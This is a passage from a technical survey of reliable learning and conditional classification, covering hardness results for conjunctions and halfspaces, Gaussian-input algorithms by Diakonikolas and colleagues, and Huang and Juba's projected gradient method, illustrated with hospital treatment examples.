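| Logistic regression | 4.4% at 10.7% | 19% at 21.6% | 17.4% at 33.6% |
| Boosted trees | 3.8% at 9.7% | 19% at 20.2% | 17.5% at 35% |
| Neural network | 4.4% at 7.6% | 20.4% at 17.3% | 16.5% at 21% |

The 3-DNFs beat LIME on both measures. Anchors had about a quarter of the 3-DNFs' error but much lower coverage, so the comparison doesn't show which would do better at equal coverage. Juba and Li point out that only their method has a theoretical guarantee. With 36 features and $k = 3$, though, $\sqrt{n^k}$ is 216 even before logarithms and constants, so the guarantee is informative only if the best 3-DNF errs on less than 0.5% of the loans it covers. Their single-threaded program took about two days to compute a reference class. They suggest running it in parallel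 or using the simpler method for short rules.

### Why conjunctions are hard

Finding a single conjunction is not necessarily easier than finding a k-DNF with thousands of terms. Conjunctions can be long, so there are far too many to check one by one. Elimination joins errorless terms with "or", which generally does not produce a conjunction.

Allowing the learner to output any kind of classifier probably doesn't help. A learner that could always do nearly as well as the best errorless conjunction could also learn DNF formulas from clean labels, which is a famous open problem. In that problem, an unknown DNF with $s$ terms of any length determines every label. The learner must find a classifier with error below any chosen level, for every input distribution, in time polynomial in $n$, $s$ and the inverse of that level.

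Kalai and Kanade outline the argument. Suppose half of all patients are positive. Each positive patient satisfies at least one of the $s$ terms, so some term holds for at least $1/s$ of the positives. It never holds for a negative patient, because the whole DNF would then hold for her too. This term is therefore a conjunction without false positives, and it misses at most $\frac12 - \frac{1}{2s}$ of all patients. A positive-reliable learner with accuracy $\varepsilon$ must come within $\varepsilon$ of that, with at most $\varepsilon$ false positives. With $\varepsilon = 1/(8s)$ its total error is at most

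$$\frac12 - \frac{1}{2s} + 2\varepsilon = \frac12 - \frac{1}{4s}.$$

For a DNF with ten terms this is 47.5%, slightly better than guessing. If the two labels are clearly unbalanced, always predicting the more common one is also better than guessing. A learner with such a small but dependable advantage is called a weak learner. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that weak learners can be used to build a classifier with error as low as desired. His technique, boosting, runs the weak learner many times, each time on a distribution that gives more weight to the cases earlier classifiers got wrong, and combines the results.

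Bshouty and Burroughs had made this connection in 2005, and they showed that accepting much lower coverage doesn't avoid it. In Juba's version of the proof, the learner might find a region with only 1% coverage in which three quarters of the labels are positive. Predicting 1 there and the more common label elsewhere is right at least 50.25% of the time. Boosting can still use this, because it only needs an advantage over random guessing that shrinks no faster than polynomially. If the output must itself be a conjunction, the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it would also solve thousands of other problems believed to be intractable.

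### What exactly is assumed to be hard

The argument so far assumes that no polynomial-time algorithm learns DNF formulas for every input distribution. Valiant asked in 1984 whether such an algorithm exists, and the fastest one known takes time exponential in roughly the cube root of $n$. Decades of failure to find a polynomial-time algorithm are some evidence for the assumption, but Durgin and Juba wanted a stronger basis and found one in random constraint problems.

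A constraint problem has $n$ unknowns, each true or false. Each constraint involves $k$ literals, such as, for $k = 3$, "$x_1$ is true, or $x_4$ is false, or $x_7$ is true". With enough random constraints, almost certainly no assignment satisfies them all. The task is to distinguish random problems from problems that have a solution, which gets easier as the number of constraints grows.

Durgin and Juba consider types of constraint that fail when all $k$ literals are false, or when all are true. They assume that for at least some of these types, no polynomial-time algorithm does the task with $n^{f(k)}$ constraints, where $f(k)$ grows without limit, however slowly, as $k$ increases. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz had based the hardness of DNF learning on a similar assumption about one type, in which at least one literal must be true. Durgin and Juba's result is stronger because an efficient learner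 for conjunctions would disprove the assumption for every type they consider.

Their proof turns constraints into training examples. It labels the given constraints 0, then replaces about half of them with new random constraints labelled 1. Suppose the original system has a solution, and that a constraint fails when all its literals are false. With a suitable choice of features, the rule "every literal in this constraint is false under the solution" is a conjunction. It never holds for an original constraint, since the solution satisfies all of those, but it holds for a new random constraint with probability $2^{-k}$, or one in eight when $k = 3$. An errorless conjunction with reasonable coverage therefore exists, and the learner must find a region that does nearly as well. If the original constraints were random, the labels are random and independent of the constraints, so no efficient learner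 can find such a region. Whether the learner succeeds therefore shows which kind of system it was given.

The assumption remains unproven, and researchers have refuted some related assumptions from 2014. Durgin and Juba support it by citing proofs that sum-of-squares, a leading family of algorithms, fails on many of these problems. A proof based on NP-hardness would be more convincing, but they also cite results suggesting that no simple proof of this kind exists when the learner may output any classifier.

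### Halfspaces inherit the difficulty

On yes-or-no features, every conjunction is also a halfspace. For example, "has the mutation, is over 70 and doesn't smoke" holds exactly when

$$x_{\text{mutation}} + x_{\text{over 70}} - x_{\text{smoker}} \ge 2.$$

The best errorless halfspace therefore identifies at least as many successes as the best errorless conjunction. A positive-reliable learner for halfspaces would have to match that halfspace, so it could also be used to learn DNF formulas. Homogeneous halfspaces are no easier to learn, because a feature that equals 1 for every patient can replace the threshold.

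Requiring the rule to include a given query point doesn't make the problem easier either. Juba and Li add the negation of each feature to every record as a new feature, so that any conjunction can be written without negations. They then use a query with "yes" for every feature. Every conjunction without negations accepts this query, so the requirement excludes none of them.

Huang and Juba conclude that finding halfspace reference classes is intractable without assumptions about the inputs, even when an errorless one exists. This conclusion depends on DNF learning being hard. The proof also requires a learner that works for every distribution, because boosting reweights the training examples in each round. The proof therefore doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm that works only for Gaussian inputs.

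## Reliable learning of halfspaces when inputs are Gaussian

In 2024, Diakonikolas and colleagues found an algorithm that learns halfspaces reliably on Gaussian inputs. Its running time grows far more slowly than that of any known agnostic learner, at a rate that depends on how evenly the best halfspace divides the inputs.

### The running time

The benchmark is the halfspace without false positives that misses the fewest successes. Its bias, $\alpha$, is the probability of its smaller side. A halfspace that predicts success for 5% of patients has a bias of 5%, and so does one that predicts success for 95%. With $d$ measurements and an excess error of $\varepsilon$, the algorithm needs

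$$d^{\,O(\log \min\{1/\alpha,\,1/\varepsilon\})}\cdot\min\left\{2^{(\log 1/\varepsilon)^{O(\log 1/\alpha)}},\; 2^{\text{poly}(1/\varepsilon)}\right\}$$

examples, where $\text{poly}(1/\varepsilon)$ is some fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$. Its running time is polynomial in that number.

Agnostic learning of the same halfspaces takes time $d^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. The standard method fits a polynomial to the labels, and the polynomial needs degree about $1/\varepsilon^2$ to approximate a halfspace's jump from 0 to 1. *The Optimality of Polynomial Regression for Agnostic Learning under Gaussian Marginals* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) proved that a broad family of algorithms can't improve on this exponent by more than a constant factor. *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) still gives this exponent as the best known.

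Before 2024, the only reliable learner for Gaussian halfspaces was one converted from an agnostic learner. Diakonikolas and colleagues give its running time as $d^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ also. But the conversion needs an agnostic learner accurate to $\varepsilon^2/2$, which would raise the exponent to about $1/\varepsilon^4$.

The table shows the exponents of $d$ with all constants omitted, using natural logarithms. The true exponents are unknown multiples of these numbers, so only their growth is meaningful.

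| Excess error | Reliable, $\alpha$ = 25% | Reliable, $\alpha$ = 5% | Agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.4 | 3.0 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1.4 | 3.0 | 1,000,000 |

The factor that doesn't involve $d$ is also sensitive to bias. If every suppressed constant were 1 and the excess error were 1%, it would be about 300 for a bias of 25% and about $10^{29}$ for a bias of 5%. For any fixed bias, it grows faster than every polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ but much more slowly than an exponential.

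Learning is also easy when the bias is very small. If the benchmark predicts success for less than $\varepsilon$ of all patients, a learner that always predicts failure misses at most $\varepsilon$ more successes than the benchmark does. The exponent of $d$ therefore never exceeds a multiple of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

### Trustworthy failures

The benchmark has no false positives, so every patient for whom the treatment failed is on the benchmark's negative side. A success is much less informative, because it can occur on either side. In agnostic learning, failures can also occur on either side, so neither label determines which side a patient is on.

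If the benchmark predicts success for at least half of all patients, the failures are enough to find a good halfspace quickly. The learner looks for the largest halfspace that contains none of them by solving

$$\min_{w,\,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle x_i, w\rangle \le t \ \text{ for every failure } x_i, \qquad \|w\| \le 1.$$

Standard methods solve this convex problem in polynomial time. The vector $w$ should have length exactly 1, but that condition isn't convex, so the problem requires only length at most 1. This relaxation is harmless when $t$ is zero or negative, because rescaling a shorter $w$ to length 1 lowers $t$ further or leaves it at zero. When the benchmark's threshold is positive, however, $w = 0$ and $t = 0$ satisfy every constraint and give a lower $t$ than the benchmark, even though $w = 0$ doesn't describe a halfspace.

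Homogeneous halfspaces always have $t = 0$, so this method learns them reliably in polynomial time. The agnostic lower bound of $d^{\Omega(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ applies even to them, so the gap between reliable and agnostic learning is widest here. The gap depends on an errorless benchmark. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows that, under a cryptographic assumption, reliable learning of homogeneous halfspaces becomes hard if the benchmark may make errors.

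The difficult case is a benchmark that predicts success for fewer than half of all patients.

### What the failures reveal

Suppose the benchmark predicts success for the 5% of patients with the highest value of some weighted score. If the score follows a standard bell curve, the cut-off is 1.64. The hospital doesn't know the weights, but it can look for directions in which the failures are distributed differently from patients in general.

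If the treatment fails for everyone below the cut-off, the average score among failures is −0.11 instead of 0. The average is still 0 in any direction perpendicular to the score, so the average input among failures points directly away from the region the hospital wants to find.

But the treatment may also work for some patients below the cut-off, which can hide the signal. If it works for everyone with a score below −1.64, the failures' scores are symmetric around 0, so they average 0. They are still less spread out than the scores of all patients. If the treatment also works for everyone between −0.48 and 0.48, that difference in spread disappears too.

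| Group | Average score | Average square | Average cube | Average fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Failures, if all scores below 1.64 fail | −0.11 | 0.82 | −0.51 | 2.0 |
| Failures, if scores from −1.64 to 1.64 fail | 0 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Failures, if scores from 0.48 to 1.64 fail, on both sides of zero | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |

These averages are called moments. In the last row, the first three moments of the failures match those of all patients, and only the fourth reveals the direction.

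Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that some moment of order at most $O(\log 1/\alpha)$ must differ between the failures and all patients. They construct a polynomial in the score that is negative below the cut-off, positive above it, and zero on average over all patients. Every failure lies below the cut-off, so the polynomial's average over the failures is negative. This average is a weighted sum of the failures' moments, so it would be zero if they all matched those of all patients.

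The constants in this proof are too large for the algorithm to run on any realistic dataset. The polynomial has degree at least 195, even for a balanced halfspace, and the construction is the same for biases of 5% and 25%. A polynomial of lower degree might suffice.

### A random walk towards the right direction

Since the hospital doesn't know the score, it has to compute moments for combinations of its measurements. For each order $m$, the algorithm averages every product of $m$ measurements over the failures, after a correction that makes the result zero for ordinary Gaussian inputs. Fifty measurements give 6.25 million such products of order four. This step produces the factor $d^{O(\log 1/\alpha)}$.

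The algorithm arranges the averages of each order in a matrix and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions that contribute most to it. These directions span a subspace whose dimension doesn't depend on $d$. The hidden direction has a significant component in this subspace, so a random direction from the subspace has a reasonable chance of pointing partly along it.

The trustworthy failures help here as well. If the algorithm uses all the labels, the signal weakens as failures become rarer, and the dimension of the subspace can grow as a power of $1/\varepsilon$. If it uses only the failures, their rarity largely cancels out and the dimension grows only as a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For very small biases, the exponent of the logarithm is so high that using all the labels is better, so the running time contains the minimum of two expressions.

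One such direction is only a rough guess, so the algorithm improves it step by step:

1. Start with a random direction $w$ and the threshold that corresponds to $\alpha$.
2. Measure the false positives among the patients whom this halfspace accepts. Stop if they make up at most $\varepsilon/2$ of all patients.
3. Otherwise, keep only the accepted patients and ignore their position along $w$. Compute the moments of the failures in the remaining $d-1$ dimensions and pick a random direction $v$ from the resulting subspace.
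4. Move $w$ a small step towards $v$ and return to step 2. After a fixed number of steps, halve the step size.

Step 3 works because the accepted patients still follow a Gaussian distribution in the remaining dimensions. If $w$ points even slightly in the right direction, there is also a halfspace with none of their failures on its positive side and a threshold no farther from the centre than the original one. The remaining problem is therefore a smaller version of the same problem. In their overview, Diakonikolas and colleagues describe this step as conditioning on a thin strip, but the detailed algorithm uses the whole accepted region.

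If the correlation between $v$ and the hidden direction is $c$, a step of size $c/2$ raises the correlation between $w$ and the hidden direction by at least $c^2/8$. But the algorithm can't check whether a particular step raised this correlation. Two halfspaces that point in very different directions can have nearly the same error, so a step in the right direction might not reduce the number of false positives.

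The algorithm therefore takes its steps without checking whether each one is good, and starts again if the final result is poor. If each step is good with probability one third, $T$ steps in a row are all good with probability $3^{-T}$, so the algorithm needs about $3^T$ attempts, which is 59,049 for $T = 10$. If $c$ stays at 0.1, each good step adds only 0.00125 to the correlation, and the algorithm may need 800 good steps in a row, or about $10^{381}$ attempts. These repetitions account for the second factor in the running time.

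To check the final halfspace, the hospital only has to measure false positives. The threshold ensures that the halfspace accepts as many patients as the benchmark does, so if nearly all of them are successes, it can't miss many more successes than the benchmark. The hospital doesn't need to know $\alpha$, because it can try values from one half downwards in steps of $\varepsilon/100$ and keep the first halfspace that passes this check.

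### A lower bound for algorithms that use averages

Diakonikolas and colleagues also prove that statistical query algorithms cannot avoid the exponent $\log(1/\alpha)$. Such an algorithm chooses a function of a patient's measurements and label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over all patients to within some tolerance $\tau$. It doesn't see individual records. Estimating an average to within $\tau$ takes about $1/\tau^2$ examples, so a small tolerance corresponds to a large sample. Many standard methods, including polynomial regression, can work using only such averages.

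The theorem applies when $\alpha$ is below some small constant and $\varepsilon$ is less than $\alpha/3$. In that case, every statistical query algorithm for the problem needs either a tolerance of at most

$$d^{-\Omega(\log 1/\alpha)}$$

or a number of queries that is exponential in some power of $d$.

The proof compares two hypothetical hospitals. In the first, every outcome is a coin flip. In the second, the treatment always works for the top $\alpha$ of patients in some hidden direction. The other patients' outcomes hide this, as in the table of moments, because the treatment fails for half of all patients and the first $n$ moments of both the failures and the successes match those of the whole population.

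A reliable learner could tell the hospitals apart by how many patients it selects. In the first, half of the patients it selects are failures, so it can select at most $2\varepsilon$ of all patients. In the second, it has to find nearly as many successes as the hidden region contains, so it selects at least $\alpha - \varepsilon$. With $\alpha$ = 6% and $\varepsilon$ = 1%, it selects at most 2% of patients in the first hospital and at least 5% in the second.

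The two hospitals look almost the same to a statistical query algorithm. Low-degree polynomials have the same averages in both. Other queries can detect the difference only if they are sensitive to the hidden direction, which could be any of exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions.

The remaining question is how many moments the labels can hide. By linear programming duality, suitable labels exist unless some polynomial of degree at most $n$ gets more than half of its average absolute value from the top $\alpha$ of the bell curve. Low-degree polynomials grow too slowly for that if

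$$\alpha \le \frac{3^{-2n}}{4}.$$

In this construction, hiding one more moment requires a region nine times smaller, so the number of hidden moments grows in proportion to $\log(1/\alpha)$.

The 2021 lower bound for agnostic learning uses the same technique, but in that setting the labels on both sides of the halfspace can help hide it. Together, the results prove that reliable learning is easier than agnostic learning for statistical query algorithms. An algorithm that works with individual records could in principle avoid both bounds. Parity rules are the best-known example of a class where access to records helps, since they are easy to learn from clean labels by combining records but not by using statistical queries.

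The lower bound also leaves open whether the second factor in the running time is necessary. Diakonikolas and colleagues ask whether some algorithm can run in time $d^{O(\log 1/\alpha)}$ times a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. Such an algorithm would avoid the enormous number of repetitions.

### Small regions and other distributions

A halfspace that selects few patients is therefore harder to learn than one that selects nearly half. A low conditional error makes learning harder still, because it requires an $\varepsilon$ well below the region's coverage. Durgin and Juba's conversion sets $\varepsilon$ to half the product of coverage and conditional error, which is 0.01% for a region with 1% coverage and a conditional error of 2%. The exponent of $d$ is then a multiple of 4.6, compared with a multiple of 100 million for agnostic learning. But even with every suppressed constant set to 1,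 the other factor is about $2^{10{,}000}$.

Fully reliable learning has the same difficulty, because the regions where it predicts success and failure can't both cover more than half of all patients. If the hospital can safely predict failure for 60% of patients and success for 20%, the convex program finds the failure region, but finding the success region requires the random walk.

*Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) extended the logarithmic exponent to rules that combine $k$ halfspaces. For positive-reliable learning, the rule may predict success if a patient lies in at least one of the halfspaces. All the failures then lie outside every halfspace, so they can again be trusted. The exponent of $d$ is $O(\log(k/\varepsilon))$, but the factor that doesn't involve $d$ is still very large.

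Their algorithm also allows inputs that aren't exactly Gaussian. It requires every event $E$ to satisfy

$$Q(E) \le \frac{1}{\sigma}\,P(E)^{1/q},$$

where $Q$ is the actual distribution, $P$ is the Gaussian one, and $\sigma$ and $q$ are fixed numbers. Events that are very rare under the Gaussian distribution must therefore also be rare among real patients. A Gaussian distribution with a moderately shifted average meets this condition, as does any distribution whose density is at most ten times the Gaussian density. Records with yes-or-no features don't, because a Gaussian measurement has probability zero of being exactly 0 or 1.

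## Learning a classifier together with the region where it works

Reliable learning is useful only if some sizeable region contains no errors, which is rare in medical records. Conditional classification instead compares the learner's conditional error with the lowest that any permitted region achieves, even if that isn't zero. The learner chooses the classifier along with the region, because the best classifier for one region may do badly elsewhere.

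Huang and Juba gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for this problem with a guarantee relative to the best pair of classifier and selector. It works for Gaussian inputs and homogeneous halfspace selectors.

### The definition

Let $C$ be a finite class of classifiers, and let $a$ and $b$ be the lower and upper limits on coverage. The benchmark is

$$\text{opt} = \min_{c \in C,\; a \le \Pr[x \in S] \le b} \Pr[c(x) \ne y \mid x \in S].$$

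An algorithm with approximation factor $K$ must return, with high probability, a classifier in $C$ and a region within the coverage limits such that the classifier's error conditional on the region is at most $K \cdot \text{opt}$. This must hold even when the labels are arbitrary.

Suppose a hospital has two candidate rules. Rule A errs on 10% of patients in every part of the population. Rule B errs on 1% of the patients with above-average blood pressure and on 35% of the others, or 18% overall. If the hospital first picks the rule with the lowest overall error, it picks A, and no selector can then bring the error below 10%. In conditional classification, the hospital can pick B, accept only patients with above-average blood pressure, and get a conditional error of 1%.

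If the class of classifiers is finite, the learner can find the best region for each one and compare the results. The hard part is finding the region for one fixed classifier $c$. Huang and Juba first relabel the data so that, from here on, $y = 1$ means that $c$ is wrong about a patient and $y = 0$ means that it is right. The task is then to find a halfspace that contains as few 1s as possible.

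### Why an ordinary learner doesn't solve it

The relabelled problem looks like ordinary classification. A region $S$ amounts to a prediction that $c$ is right inside it and wrong outside it. This prediction can fail in two ways, by accepting a patient whom $c$ gets wrong or by refusing one whom $c$ gets right:

$$\text{err}(S) = \Pr[y=1,\, x\in S] + \Pr[y=0,\, x\notin S].$$

The second term is the share of needless refusals. It equals all of $c$'s correct predictions minus the accepted ones, and the accepted ones equal the coverage minus the accepted errors:

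$$\Pr[y=0,\, x\notin S] = \Pr[y=0] - \Pr[x\in S] + \Pr[y=1,\, x\in S].$$

The accepted errors therefore appear twice in the total. Writing them as coverage times conditional error gives Huang and Juba's identity:

$$\text{err}(S) = 2\Pr[x\in S]\,\Pr[y=1 \mid x\in S] + \Pr[y=0] - \Pr[x\in S].$$

For example, suppose there are 1,000 patients, the coverage is 50%, the conditional error is 10%, and the classifier is correct for about 60% of all patients.

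| | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Refused | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The identity gives $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.6 - 0.5 = 0.2$. The table gives the same answer, with 50 accepted errors and 150 needless refusals among 1,000 patients.

For ordinary agnostic learning of halfspaces on Gaussian inputs, polynomial-time algorithms achieve an error of at most a constant times the best possible. The identity shows why this guarantee doesn't help here. Suppose the classifier is right about 80% of patients, and some halfspace with 50% coverage contains none of its errors. The conditional error is 0, but $\text{err}(S)$ is 0.3, because out of every 1,000 patients the halfspace refuses 300 whom the classifier is right about. A learner that guarantees at most twice the best error may return a halfspace with an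 error of 0.6. If that halfspace also has 50% coverage, its conditional error is 30%, which is worse than the 20% from accepting everyone. Even a factor of 5/3 allows a conditional error of 20% at that coverage.

For homogeneous halfspaces on Gaussian inputs, an additive guarantee for either $\text{err}(S)$ or the conditional error also holds for the other. These halfspaces all have 50% coverage, so for each of them $\text{err}(S)$ equals the conditional error plus the same constant, $\Pr[y=0] - 1/2$. But the exponent in the running time of the known agnostic learners grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the additive error, so small errors take too much computation.

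Fairness auditing, where an auditor looks for a subgroup that a decision rule treats differently, has a similar problem. Without assumptions about the inputs, auditing is equivalent to agnostic learning. But Hsu, Huang and Juba showed in 2024, under a cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm achieves a useful multiplicative guarantee for auditing halfspaces on Gaussian inputs, although efficient algorithms do achieve one for agnostic learning.

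### The projected gradient method

The learner needs a measure that ignores refused patients. Counting accepted errors does this, but the count is hard to minimize step by step, because a small rotation of the halfspace usually leaves it unchanged. Huang and Juba replace the count with

$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot \max(0, \langle x, w\rangle)\right].$$

Correct predictions and refused patients add nothing to $L$. Each wrong prediction on an accepted patient adds that patient's score $\langle x, w\rangle$, which is the distance from the boundary when $w$ has length 1. Rotating the halfspace changes these distances smoothly, so the learner can compute which way to rotate it to reduce $L$.

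The quantity $L$ has a trivial minimum at $w = 0$, and shortening $w$ always reduces it without changing the halfspace. The algorithm therefore moves $w$ only at right angles to itself and restores its length to 1 after each step. For each classifier, it works as follows:

1. Label every example 1 if the classifier is wrong about it and 0 otherwise.
2. Start with any vector $w$ of length 1.
3. Draw a fresh batch of examples. For each accepted error, take its position $x$ and remove the part that lies along $w$. Add up the results and divide by the size of the whole batch.
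4. Subtract a small multiple $\beta$ of this average from $w$, then rescale $w$ to length 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times, then run the whole search again from the opposite starting vector.
6. Count the accepted errors of every vector from both searches on new examples, and keep the best.

The algorithm then returns the classifier and halfspace with the fewest accepted errors overall.

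Suppose the hospital uses two measurements, weight and blood pressure, each in standard units with an average of 0. It starts with $w = (0, 1)$, which accepts everyone with above-average blood pressure. In a batch of ten patients, the classifier misclassifies three of the accepted patients, at $(2, 0.1)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$. Removing the part along $w$ leaves the weights 2, 1 and −0.5, which add up to 2.5, or 0.25 when averaged over the batch. With $\beta = 0.4$, the vector moves to $(-0.1, 1)$. The first patient's score is now $-0.2 + 0.1 = -0.1$, so the new halfspace refuses her but still accepts the other two.

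Step 6 is necessary because the vector with the lowest $L$ may not have the fewest errors. An error at distance 1 from the boundary adds as much to $L$ as ten errors at distance 0.1. The search also may not find the vector with the lowest $L$, because it only has to reach one where the average in step 3, called the projected gradient, is close to zero.

### Why the steps lead towards the best halfspace

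Let $v$ be the direction of the best halfspace, and let $\varepsilon$ be its joint error. Suppose the angle between $w$ and $v$ is less than 90 degrees. Of the patients whom the current halfspace accepts, the best halfspace accepts some and refuses the rest. In two dimensions, these refused patients lie in a wedge between the two boundary lines.

The best halfspace contains few errors, so if the current one contains many, nearly all of them are in the wedge. Each step moves $w$ away from the average position of the accepted errors. The wedge is on the side of the current halfspace that points away from $v$, so the step turns $w$ towards $v$.

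Errors that both halfspaces accept can pull in the opposite direction. Because the labels can be arbitrary, Huang and Juba have to assume the worst case, in which these rare errors lie far out, where each has a large effect, and the more common errors in the wedge lie close to the point where they have no effect.

If errors in the wedge have a small probability $p$, their pull is weakest when they fill a thin strip next to that point. The width of the strip is proportional to $p$, and so is the average pull of each error in it. The total pull towards $v$ is therefore at least about $2.5p^2$. The shared errors have probability at most $\varepsilon$, and their pull is strongest when they occupy the extreme tail of the bell curve. It is then at most about $\varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$. The step goes the right way if

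$$2.5\,p^2 > \varepsilon\sqrt{2\ln(1/\varepsilon)},$$

which holds once $p$ is somewhat larger than $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This is where the square root in the guarantee comes from. With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01%, the shared errors can pull with a strength of at most about 0.0004. If errors in the wedge make up 4.4% of all patients, they pull the other way with a strength of at least 0.0047.

Huang and Juba prove that the negative of the projected gradient, which is the direction of the step, points towards $v$ whenever the current joint error is at least

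$$\frac52\left(\varepsilon\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}\right)^{1/2}.$$

The gradient also has to become small eventually, because the search can take only a limited number of steps with a large gradient. $L$ is never negative, and it is at most 0.4 for a vector of length 1. A step with a gradient of length $G$ lowers $L$ by about $\beta G^2$ on average, apart from a small sampling error, and rescaling $w$ never raises $L$.

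The angle between the starting vector and $v$ has to be below 90 degrees. The hospital doesn't know $v$, so it runs two searches from opposite vectors. If one points away from $v$, the other points towards it. In the search that starts below 90 degrees, each step turns $w$ towards $v$ as long as the joint error is above the bound, so the angle stays below 90 degrees. At such an angle, a vector with a joint error above the bound has a substantial gradient, so when the gradient becomes small, the joint error must be below the bound.

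### The size of the guarantee

Coverage is always one half, so the conditional error is twice the joint error. The table therefore lists twice the benchmark's joint error and twice the bound for the best vector in the search. It leaves out the error from comparing vectors on a finite sample, which more data would reduce.

| Joint error of the best region, $\varepsilon$ | Its conditional error | Bound on the learner's conditional error |
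|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 1.0% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 26% |
| 1% | 2% | 73% |
| 2% | 4% | 99% |

If $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.4%, the bound on the conditional error exceeds 50%, the error rate of a coin flip. The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee to a hospital whose best region has a conditional error of 4%. To guarantee a conditional error of 1%, the hospital needs a region in which the classifier errs on only about one patient in 460,000. These figures may be optimistic, because the theorem holds only for "sufficiently small" $\varepsilon$.

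The number of examples is an even larger obstacle. Measuring the gradient precisely enough takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples per step. The published theorem requires $12d^2\ln(8|C|/\delta)/\varepsilon^4$ steps, where $|C|$ is the number of classifiers. Multiplying the two gives about

$$\frac{d^2}{\varepsilon^6}$$

examples, before constants and logarithms. With ten measurements and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01%, that is $10^{26}$ examples. An earlier version of the work gave $d/\varepsilon^6$, or $10^{25}$. A larger $\varepsilon$ reduces the number, but at 0.4%, where the guarantee is about as good as a coin flip, the published bound is still more than $10^{16}$. No value of $\varepsilon$ gives the hospital an informative guarantee from a realistic amount of data.

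These are worst-case bounds, and the method may do much better on real data. Each step takes little computation, and the total running time is polynomial, whereas the exponent in the additive learners' running time grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The theorem is valuable mainly because it shows that a polynomial-time algorithm can approach zero conditional error as the best region's error approaches zero, whatever the data look like outside the region.

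Huang and Juba believe the square root can be improved. Ordinary agnostic learning on Gaussian inputs achieves error within a constant factor of opt. In simpler problems where most of the data may be corrupt, other researchers have used higher moments to bring the error close to proportional to opt. The known hardness results, including the one Huang and Juba proved in 2026 for homogeneous halfspaces, rule out only small additive errors, so they do not exclude such an improvement.

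### From a finite list to sparse linear classifiers

The algorithm runs a separate search for each classifier, so it can't handle an infinite class directly. Huang and Juba extend it to sparse linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of a few measurements with a threshold. This class is infinite because even two measurements can be weighted in infinitely many ways.

List learning reduces the possible classifiers to a finite list of candidates. It guarantees only that at least one candidate is close to the classifier that works on the good part of the data. When the good part is small, it may be impossible to identify a single answer. *Conditional Linear Regression* (2018), which predicts numbers rather than labels, looks for perhaps 10% of the data in which a linear formula fits well. If the data consist of ten equal groups that each follow a different formula, there is no basis for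 choosing one, but a list can contain all ten.

A classifier that uses two measurements has two unknown weights when the threshold is fixed at 1, so two equations determine it. For every pair of measurements and every pair of past patients, the algorithm finds the line through the two patients, shifts it slightly so that both are on the correct side, and adds the resulting classifier to the list.

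This is enough because of a standard fact about linear programming. The weights that classify a given set of patients correctly are the solutions of a set of linear inequalities. If any solution exists, there is one at a corner, where two of the inequalities hold exactly. The algorithm isn't told which patients belong to the good region, but it tries every pair, including the one that defines this corner. The resulting classifier is correct on every past patient in the good region whom the best classifier gets right. With enough such patients, it is also accurate for future ones.

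Juba used the same idea for regression in *Conditional Sparse Linear Regression* (2016), where a formula with $s$ weights takes $s+1$ equations because the size of the error is also unknown. Elchanan Mossel and Madhu Sudan pointed out that the idea also works for classifiers.

With only a list, the hospital can't determine which classifier to use for which patients. RANSAC, a 1981 method that also finds linear formulas for part of a dataset, has this limitation because it gives no rule for recognizing which cases a formula will fit. *Conditional Sparse $\ell_p$-norm Regression With Optimal Probability* (2018) showed that list-learning algorithms for regression generally lead to algorithms that also find the region. For classification, Huang and Juba find the region by running the gradient search on every classifier in the list.

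The list has up to $(md)^s$ entries for $m$ past patients, $d$ measurements and $s$ nonzero weights. For $d = 10$, $s = 2$ and $\varepsilon$ = 0.01%, the required sample is about 150,000 patients, ignoring constants. There are 45 pairs of measurements and about 11 billion pairs of patients, so the list has about 500 billion classifiers. The searches can share the same examples, and the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length, but computing time grows in proportion to the length. The closest classifier in the list may also have twice the joint error of the best one, which raises the bound on conditional error in the example from 8.7% to about 12%.

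The number of classifiers grows exponentially with $s$, so the method is efficient only when $s$ is a small fixed number. Huang and Juba leave open whether efficient list learning is possible for linear classifiers that use all the measurements, although others have found polynomial-time algorithms for the corresponding regression problem.

### Coverage is always one half

Because coverage is fixed, the algorithm doesn't use the limits $a$ and $b$, and the hospital can't trade coverage for accuracy. Huang and Juba call this a major drawback, since conditional classification is most useful when the selector can pick out a minority.

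Suppose the classifier makes no errors on the 20% of patients with the highest value of some score and errs on 30% of everyone else, for an overall error of 24%. A selector with a suitable threshold could accept only the top 20% and make no errors. A homogeneous halfspace has to accept another 30% of all patients, and the classifier errs on 30% of those, so the best possible conditional error is 18%. The algorithm's guarantee is relative to this 18%, so it is of no use here.

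The opposite problem arises when the classifier is reliable for most patients. If it makes no errors on 80% of them, a homogeneous halfspace still excludes half of all patients, so at least 30% miss out on a correct prediction. The halfspace might also exclude the particular patient who needs a prediction. A later version of the method prevents this.

Replacing the threshold with a feature that equals 1 for every patient doesn't work, because the proof assumes that every feature follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), and a constant feature doesn't. When Huang and Juba compared the known results later in 2025, they listed no polynomial-time guarantee for conditional classification with general halfspaces, even on Gaussian inputs.

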